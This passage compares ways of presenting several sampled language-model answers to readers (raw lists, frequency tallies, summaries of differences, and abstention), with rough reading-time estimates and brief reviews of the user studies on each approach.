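The simplest display is a raw list. It omits nothing, but it gets longer with every candidate, and the experiments above give little reason to think that it helps people find the true answer. Swoopes and colleagues set a limit of two minutes for one answer and four minutes for ten answers without highlighting, which allowed a fifth as much time per answer. These limits don't show how long people actually spent reading.

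The table gives rough times for reading ten candidates at 240 words per minute. Each candidate is 180 words long, the maximum length in the Nobel experiment. The lengths of the added notes are assumptions.

| Display | Words to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, for comparison | 180 | 45 seconds |
| All ten answers | 1,800 | 7.5 minutes |
| One answer and a 20-word tally | 200 | 50 seconds |
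| One answer and a 60-word summary of differences | 240 | 1 minute |
| A 20-word refusal | 20 | 5 seconds |

A tally would show, for example, that four of ten samples gave 1989, four gave 1999 and two gave 1994. It includes the frequencies that an unweighted list omits, and it takes seconds to read. Lee and colleagues suggest showing these frequencies as percentage confidence scores, with a passage for each of the two most common answers, but they didn't test this. When all ten samples agree, a tally may also lead to correlation neglect, in which readers treat the samples as independent evidence even though they come from the same model. A developer could reduce that risk by stating how often the model has been right when all ten samples agreed, after testing it on questions with known answers.

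Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays: individual verdicts, verdicts with the margin and an estimated confidence, and one combined answer with access to the rest. Each display would explain how much disagreement to expect. They also want a minority answer to stay visible if it warns of a serious risk. For example, a patient should see a warning that two drugs are dangerous together even if it appears in only two of ten samples.

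A summary of differences shows where the candidates disagree, such as on the founding year, and leaves out the text they all share. The paired gender translations described earlier work this way. There is little evidence for longer answers. Swoopes and colleagues tested highlighting, a related aid, and found no measurable effect on their 19 participants. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging conflicting reasons so that people can compare them easily, but warn that filtering out too much disagreement could encourage overreliance. A summary written by a model can also introduce errors.

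With abstention, the system declines to answer when its samples disagree too much, so the reader doesn't have to compare them. The evidence for it comes from tests of models rather than readers. In the agreement tests described earlier, abstention made GPT-4.1 mini much more accurate but barely helped GPT-4.1. Users lose every correct answer that the system withholds, plus the time it takes to look that answer up elsewhere. Abstention also can't stop an error that every sample repeats, and a reader who knows that the system refuses doubtful questions may trust that error even more.
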